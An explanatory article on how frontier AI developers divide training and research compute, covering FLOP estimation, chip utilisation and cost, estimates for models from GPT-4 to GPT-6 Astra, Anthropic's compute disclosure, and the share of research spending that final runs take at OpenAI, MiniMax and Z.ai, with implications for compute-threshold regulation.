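# How frontier AI developers divide their training compute, and what it means for forecasting and regulation

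## How developers use computing power and how it is measured

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. They train and run these models on specialised chips, and the largest companies own or rent hundreds of thousands of them. Compute is the amount of calculation the chips do. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Because the same chip can serve customers one hour and run experiments the next, a developer has to keep deciding how to divide its compute.

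In public debate, people mostly overlook how developers divide their training compute. They attribute gains in AI capability to a single event, the large training run that ends in a released model, and most laws on frontier AI are based on the same view.

### Counting the arithmetic

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Many writers abbreviate both to "FLOPs", which makes them easy to confuse.

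Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. An outsider can estimate its compute from two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable values inside it, and the tokens, or word fragments, in the text it trains on. The rule is

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. Processing one token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. That pass takes about twice as much computation as the first, or another 4 FLOP per parameter.

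The rule works well for Meta's Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest version has 405 billion parameters and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta gives.

The rule needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on any one token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a large public database of AI models, counts only the active parameters in these models. The rule also leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, but this makes little difference for most pretraining. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, puts the omission at about 2% of the total for its model Beam.

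The rule is less useful for reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the first model towards the better ones. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, which take about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while learning from it takes the usual 6. Estimating the compute therefore requires knowing both how many tokens the model generated and how many it learned from.

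### Chip-hours, utilisation and cost

A developer pays for chips by time. One chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, whether or not it spends that hour calculating. Converting chip-hours to FLOP therefore requires a measure of utilisation. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines utilisation as the rate at which the chips carry out the model's own arithmetic, divided by their combined peak rate. Chips never reach their peak in practice because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

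Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization for large training runs, and Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3. Newer and faster chips can be harder to use fully. Reflection got 21% in the steady phase of Beam's pretraining, 18% when the slow minutes after each restart are included, and 7.7% in a later stage with very long texts. Figures for RL are lower still and less certain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

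Two published runs show that chip-hours can be a poor guide to FLOP, even when the chips' peak speed is known. DeepSeek's V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while Beam has 23.4 billion and was trained on 23.8 trillion. By the rule above, each took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed, which implies that DeepSeek achieved about 35% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. (DeepSeek used a faster 8-bit format for part of the work, so 35% somewhat overstates how fully it used the chips.) Reflection used 6,144 chips for about 20 days to pretrain Beam, or 3 million chip-hours, and each chip has more than twice the H800's peak speed.

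Low utilisation accounts for part of the difference, and interruptions for the rest. Only 77% of the time in Beam's pretraining run went into training steps kept in the final model. The job recovered from 103 interruptions, typically losing about an hour to each restart. Chip-hours give little indication of FLOP unless one also knows which chip the developer used and how well.

With a price per chip-hour, the same quantities turn FLOP into money. Denain and Wu use this conversion:

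cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

An H100-class chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation it does about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need 2.9 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 80 million chip-hours. It would take about 33 days on 100,000 chips and cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own run.

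The estimated cost of the same run varies from $120 million to $560 million across the ranges Denain and Wu allow for pretraining utilisation (15–35%) and price ($1.50–3.00). Two dollars is a fair round number for older chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds a median on-demand price of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips from 2020–2023 that includes the H100. The median for the newest group, whose chips do more work per hour, is $5.45.

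### What the chips do

DeepSeek reported that the official training run for V3 cost $5.6 million. The company said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Following a model through its development shows how much such a figure can leave out.

Researchers begin with small experiments, training small models, or larger ones briefly, to test one idea at a time. Meta's team evaluated each new dataset by taking a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and finishing its training on a mixture in which the new data made up 30%. Much of this work produces nothing usable. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an analysis of the compute logs for the Moshi model, attributes almost 14% of the project's total compute to debugging and failed runs.

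Developers then do test runs for a particular large model. Before pretraining the largest Llama 3, Meta trained a series of models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each, so even the biggest test used almost 4,000 times less compute than the real run. Developers also use existing models to generate training material, called synthetic data, for new ones. In an essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

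Pretraining comes next, followed by post-training, which is all the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Post-training includes RL and often distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, usually larger one. Post-training can use a great deal of compute. For Beam, Reflection ran RL on 10,500 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts.

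Developers also use compute for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Some of this happens inside the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research is automated, lists coding and research agents as examples. The last use is serving customers through chatbots, paid APIs and other products.

Research compute is all the computing power a company uses to develop models, but not to serve customers. The final training run is the part of research compute used for the pretraining and post-training that directly produce a released model. The rest is experimental compute: running small experiments and test runs, generating synthetic data, running agents that help researchers, and training models of any size that the company never releases.

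Deciding what to count in each category takes some judgement. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from an R1-series model during V3's post-training, but V3's total excludes the chip-hours used to create that model. Internal inference is also hard to classify, since an agent's compute counts as research when it writes training code but not when it drafts a sales presentation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that companies probably already track their compute closely, and that the main difficulty is sorting it into categories.

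### Why one large run became the unit

The final training run is only one item on this list. It gets so much attention largely because of scaling laws, the regular relationships between the compute a developer uses for pretraining and the quality of the resulting model. Quality is measured by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. The relationship was strikingly regular over more than six orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, an improvement of 11%.

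Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then asked how to spend a given budget. They trained over 400 models and fitted their losses to the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more data, and the best choice turned out to be to increase both in roughly equal proportion. Their own model, Chinchilla, bore this out. It had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model called Gopher, four times the data and the same compute, and it performed better across a large range of tasks.

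This made planning much easier. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers typically have enough compute to train their largest models only once, and developers could now use a set of small runs to predict what to expect. Meta's extrapolation from its own small runs suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens for its compute budget, very close to what it eventually trained.

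A single number thus summarised most of what mattered about a model, and both forecasters and legislators used it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the common measure as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Epoch AI finds that this figure has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, a trend forecasters can extrapolate. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains thresholds such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act as a way to identify the few models that might be dangerous and leave the great majority alone. Training compute suited legislators because a developer roughly knows the figure before training starts, an auditor can check it afterwards, and it means much the same at every company. It was also a fair proxy at the time. When the EU drafted its act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute,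 according to the essay by Epoch AI and the DeepMind newsletter's writers. At the end of 2024, pretraining still accounted for 96% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, and post-training for 0.2%.

Beam, two years later, does not fit that pattern. Its four weeks of RL took about 7 million chip-hours if all 10,500 chips ran throughout, more than twice as many as its pretraining. The gap is smaller in FLOP because RL uses chips inefficiently; if RL ran at 5% utilisation, the two stages would be about equal. This example comes from one developer and covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that experimental compute, which falls outside that run, takes most of the research budget at the three companies they examined.

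Testing the claim that frontier development has moved from occasional very large runs towards many smaller and continuous uses of compute requires evidence of change over time. A large experimental budget today is not enough, because budgets may have looked much the same in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues were already training hundreds of small models to plan a single large one.

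## The size of the largest training runs since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute, and most of its competitors have disclosed just as little since. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3 is one of the few totals a developer has published for a model near the frontier.

Many of the other figures come from Epoch AI, whose method depends on what information it can find. If it knows roughly which chips a developer used and for how long, it bases its estimate on those. If it knows only what a run cost, it converts the cost into FLOP. If it knows neither, it estimates compute from how much other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this last method on models whose compute is public, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

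All the figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, apart from Meta's own number for Llama 3.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and duration |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's disclosure |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, duration and xAI's statements |
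| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative, from smaller Claude models |

The GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is fairly well supported. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The figure is about one third of what those chips could have done in that time at peak speed, which is a normal utilisation for a large run.

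The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, that is 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate from chips deserves more weight here because many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and a method that infers compute from performance will underestimate the compute of any model that performed badly for its size. It will also overestimate the compute of a developer that trains more efficiently than its peers.

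Only a cost estimate is available for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost at around $500 million. At $160 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the rate worked out earlier for H100s at 35% utilisation, this would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or less if much of the money was spent on RL. Some observers have said that xAI did a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a claim Transformer calls dubious.

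The compute used in the largest training run in Epoch AI's data grew about 22-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, in under two years, or roughly fivefold a year. Compute for the best models grew much more slowly. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. So even before GPT-5, the largest run often did not produce the best model.

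### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. If GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had followed that pattern, it would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI infers that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but gives no total for GPT-5.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September of that year, they began to release reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute now improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less. Epoch AI's illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, so tripling pretraining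 would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add $4 million.

Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. By that estimate, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

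This explains why a smaller run could be good enough, but OpenAI could presumably have made an even better model by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that nobody could scale RL that quickly. In RL, a larger model needs more time and compute for each attempt. Developers also had to run many experiments to find what worked, and to design and collect good training tasks. Using GPT-4.5's level of compute for RL on a smaller model would have been limited by the same lack of experiments and tasks.

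OpenAI was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. (Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5.) So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

A shortage of chips also made a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP seem unlikely. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of this size would take at least 200,000 of them. If those were H100s at 35% utilisation, the run would last about five and a half months. Josh You thought that using half the company's chips for even three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

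OpenAI may simply have wanted a smaller model because it costs less to serve. Epoch AI gives this explanation little weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. But OpenAI would have had to finish the large model first, and Epoch AI itself argues that it had no time to do so. The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

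### What happened with GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it within eight months, and further growth would then noticeably enlarge the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that shortages of pretraining data or RL tasks might hinder this growth.

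OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes it as OpenAI's largest training project to date. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters before the launch that the company had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas, a first for the company.

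The source gives neither a FLOP total nor a duration, but the number of chips allows a rough check. Suppose they were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would pass the low estimate for GPT-4.5 (1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in about two weeks and the high estimate (4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in a little over two months. Large pretraining runs often last about three months, so Epoch AI's forecast was very probably right.

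It is harder to tell whether its reasoning was right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would fit almost any division of the compute. Training compute has not gone back to growing a hundredfold with each GPT generation. If it had, GPT-6 would have needed 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take about 36 years on the same 100,000 chips.

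### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also acknowledged that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Kaplan (2026) released the company's pretraining loss curve the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

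If the chip-based estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is right, some frontier models of 2026 took less compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5 two years earlier. Anthropic had hinted at this in early 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Simon Willison quotes the comment on his blog.

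McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not say which ones stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. "Most" also refers to the number of releases, so a small model counts as much as a flagship. He did not explain how the compute was counted either. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training and RL. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, or to train a larger model from which it distilled a smaller one. A developer that distils heavily could keep nearly every release under 10²⁶ FLOP while depending on one much larger run.

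The statement also covers only one company. McCandlish said Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This is one reason Anthropic expects its proposed lower legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to affect it more than most companies.

Even so, a ceiling from the developer itself is better evidence than most outside estimates, and it led at least one estimator to revise his figures. Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed guesses about the size of frontier models, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. Replying in backslashN's thread, he now guesses a quarter of that, from 25,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, which runs half as fast on those chips as the 8-bit arithmetic he had assumed before.

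He also changed his guesses about the model itself, from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion and from 120 training tokens per parameter to 60. The usual rule (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the old guesses and 7.3 × 10²⁵ for the new ones, which is below McCandlish's ceiling.

Nesov also had to reconcile the smaller model with what he believed about Anthropic's profit margins. A smaller model should cost less to serve, so at the same prices the margin would come out too high. He now assumes that Anthropic gets about 40% of its chips' potential when serving customers, down from 60–70%. He revised four or five unknowns in response to one new fact, and a different set of adjustments might have fitted just as well, so his new numbers are reasonable guesses rather than measurements.

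### Evidence for larger runs

Anthropic's largest models may well be exceptions to McCandlish's "most". Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, its top models of 2026, may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. His calculations use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Fable. McCandlish also spoke only of released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the charts Anthropic published that day include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Their compute is unknown, and Nesov suspects that even the strongest of them may have improved because of better training methods rather than greater size.

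Anthropic could afford larger runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. If most Claude models stayed below that size, it was because Anthropic had better uses for the compute at the time.

Data centres are growing too. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, using over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double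 that by the end of 2026 and, a year later, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of 225 such runs a month, or nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Construction alone is weak evidence of how developers will use a site, because a site that can do one enormous run can equally well do hundreds of small ones. Their plans are better evidence. Anthropic intends to begin pretraining its next model in January 2027, after a delay, and Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a quarter of what he expected before McCandlish's statement, but it would still be three times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3. It would also fit what You told Transformer in 2025, that he expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

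Large training runs have not ended. It is fair to say that OpenAI paused, since Epoch AI thinks it trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, and it has no known larger run before Astra. The same is not true of xAI, which trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in the meantime, or of Anthropic, whose runs seem to have grown from a lower starting point.

Large runs have probably not become less frequent, either. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put above 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4.5, Grok 4, Astra and Fable probably exceed it too. But the number of such models may be growing more slowly than expected. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, or about 10 in a conservative scenario, and McCandlish's disclosure makes the lower figure more believable. Developers still make record-sized runs, but they now also release many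 frontier models without one.

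## What share of research compute goes into final runs

Even the largest training runs cost only a small part of what their developers spend on research. Epoch AI has estimated the share for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. OpenAI put its compute costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Nobody outside the company knows how it separated research from training, so Epoch AI combines the two.

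That gives $4 billion rather than $5 billion. OpenAI spreads the cost of its research compute over "multiple years", so the $1 billion is only part of what it spent in 2024. Epoch AI assumes two years and doubles the $1 billion, which accounts for the difference. If OpenAI used three years, its research compute cost $6 billion and final runs took 8% of it. With no adjustment, the share would be 12%.

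The documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI still considers the totals roughly right, because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue and reportedly made large losses, so it must have spent far more than $4 billion.

To estimate the cost of final runs, Epoch AI added up the costs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. This window starts one quarter later than the spending because a developer pays for training some months before a release. GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four fifths of the total, or about $390 million, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per chip-hour. The rest covers GPT-4o, the first reasoning models, the video generator Sora Turbo and various updates.

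If all three inputs were at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of the research budget. Chip counts give a similar share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If OpenAI averaged 245,000 over the year and used about three quarters of them for research, in line with its spending, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 12% of the research chip-hours, or 25% at the top of the ranges.

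### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their filings disclose how much they spent on research compute. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

They used the same one-quarter lag as for OpenAI. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. They took each model's training compute in FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars with the cost formula given earlier.

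The researchers didn't know the utilisation or the price of a chip-hour, so they ran a simulation that calculated the share 50,000 times, each time drawing both values at random from plausible ranges. Each draw used the same price for every model, because a company that pays more than expected for one run probably pays more for the others too. Errors in price therefore don't cancel out across models, which makes the final share more uncertain than if each model's price were drawn separately.

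MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed too little to determine the model's compute precisely, so Denain and Wu estimate that it probably cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. This is fairly weak support, since a product can earn a lot without costing a lot to train.

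Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but could not remove the experiments behind them from the research total. If Hailuo 02 instead cost the full $51 million, MiniMax's share would be close to half. Final runs were probably a minority of MiniMax's research compute, but the evidence is weaker than for OpenAI.

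The research totals are also somewhat uncertain, even though they come from official filings. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu list $141 million for those quarters plus the last quarter of 2024. For Z.ai, the breakdown lists $183 million for the first half of 2025, while Denain and Wu list $216 million for the full year ending in June 2025. MiniMax almost certainly spent something in late 2024, so the two analyses probably count different things. For instance, Denain and Wu's total for Z.ai covers only fees paid to outside providers, not any hardware Z.ai owns. Larger totals would make the shares of final runs smaller, so this problem does not weaken the main finding.

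### Spending and FLOP

These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP could be quite different. During a final run, engineers try hard to keep every chip busy. Experiments involve more waiting between jobs, more failures and more debugging, so a dollar spent on them usually buys less computation. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Denain and Wu do not estimate the size of this difference, so the last two columns of the table show the results if final runs get two or three times as many FLOP per dollar as the rest of research.

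| Company | Research compute spending | Final runs' share of spending | Share of FLOP if twice as efficient | Share of FLOP if three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 18% | 24% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 22% | 30% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 37% | 47% |

Final runs would make up most of OpenAI's research FLOP only if they used chips more than nine times as efficiently as its other research. At MiniMax, they would have to be about three and a half times as efficient. This efficiency gap may be narrowing, because final runs now include much more reinforcement learning, which also uses chips inefficiently.

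Spending is the better guide to what a company gave up to do a run, since a chip assigned to an experiment is unavailable for anything else even when it sits idle. Comparisons with legal thresholds or scaling laws require FLOP.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, and it spends compute testing many that do not. A company further behind can learn from the leader's results by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves, or training on that model's output. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore need less experimentation and be able to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs.

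MiniMax seems to fit this idea. Its share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has said MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which might mean Z.ai also trained on Claude's output, but the model could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

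Three companies are too few to show whether distance from the frontier affects the share of compute that goes into final runs, especially with such wide margins of error. MiniMax's share is higher than the other two, but the gap largely disappears without its video models, so it may reflect the company's products more than its distance from the frontier. The figures also come from slightly different periods, and OpenAI's depends on a single very large model. A better test would compare several leading developers with several followers over the same few years.

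If the argument is right, a follower could match a leader's model for a fraction of the original cost. But copying does not seem to remove the need for research. By Denain and Wu's central estimate, MiniMax still used more than three quarters of its research compute for work other than final runs.

### Anthropic's one-week snapshot

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that developers track how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own results for the week of 13–20 July, when about 6% of its research compute went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI.

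The two figures should not be added together, because one is based on the purpose of the work and the other on who did it, so a safety experiment run by an AI agent might count towards both. Neither measures how much compute went to final runs. Even the fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) would put experiments and the training of more capable models in one category.

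A single week is also too short to be representative. If Anthropic was pretraining a large model that week, final runs could have taken much of its research compute then and almost none a month later. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic wants to see how the allocation changes over time, which will require many more such measurements.

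A rough calculation suggests that final runs used less than half of the research compute at Anthropic too. The company reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as its research compute. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $160 million, Anthropic would have needed about 13 such runs that year to spend half of the $4.1 billion. Most of the models it released in 2026 were smaller. But the $160 million figure assumes the utilisation of a good pretraining run, and a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning would cost more for the same FLOP.

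### Growing budgets

OpenAI's total compute capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Not all of the growth went to research. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference, whereas research had taken nearly three quarters of its spending in 2024. Half of the 2025 budget would be a little over $8 billion. OpenAI's research spending therefore rose by about two thirds that year, while its total spending more than doubled. (The research compute itself grew faster than the spending, because each dollar bought more calculation than the year before.)

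Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that its fourfold annual growth is faster than OpenAI's threefold growth. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based partly on the company's stock-market filing, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. These totals include the cost of serving customers.

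Some of the recent increase comes from higher prices rather than more chips. About $5 billion of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, half the total, went on compute bought under short-term commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement in the filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic's spending has therefore probably grown faster than its computing power.

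### Has the share changed?

Final runs very probably accounted for a minority of research compute spending at all three companies in 2024 and 2025. But none of the estimates above covers 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they don't show whether that year was different.

There is some reason to think it was not very different. A three-month final run would use only about a quarter of a company's research chip-hours for the year, even if it occupied every research chip. By the leaked figures, GPT-4's run took about 26% of OpenAI's research chip-hours for a year if the 25,000 chips it used were the company's only research chips throughout that year. If OpenAI had twice as many, the run took 13%.

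This calculation is uncertain too, because OpenAI may not have had the whole cluster for a year and it also trained other models. Growth in capacity matters as well. If a company's capacity quadruples over a year, the final quarter accounts for nearly 40% of that year's computing. Final runs may well have taken a larger share of research compute in 2022 than the roughly 10% estimated for 2024, but one flagship run a year would rarely use most of a company's research compute.

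The most recent large run does not suggest a steady fall either. If OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra for three months on 100,000 chips at $5.45 per chip-hour, the median rental price for the newest generation, pretraining cost about $1.2 billion. That is about 5% of the year's research budget if half of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 goes to research. If post-training cost as much again, the share was about 9%, about the same as Epoch AI found for all final runs in 2024. The duration, the price and the split are all guesses, and OpenAI released other models in 2026, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

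Comparing single years can also be misleading, because the share depends heavily on when a company releases its largest model. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a few months later, the model would have fallen outside Epoch AI's window, and the estimated share for 2024 would have been about 2% instead of 10%. The share would then have appeared to jump the following year, even though OpenAI's research had not changed. Identifying a trend would require several years of figures from the same company.

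Experimental compute has grown a great deal in any case. If final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research budget in both 2024 and 2026, and half of its 2026 compute goes to research, its spending on the rest of its research compute rose from about $4.5 billion to more than $22 billion.

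## Why developers run so many experiments

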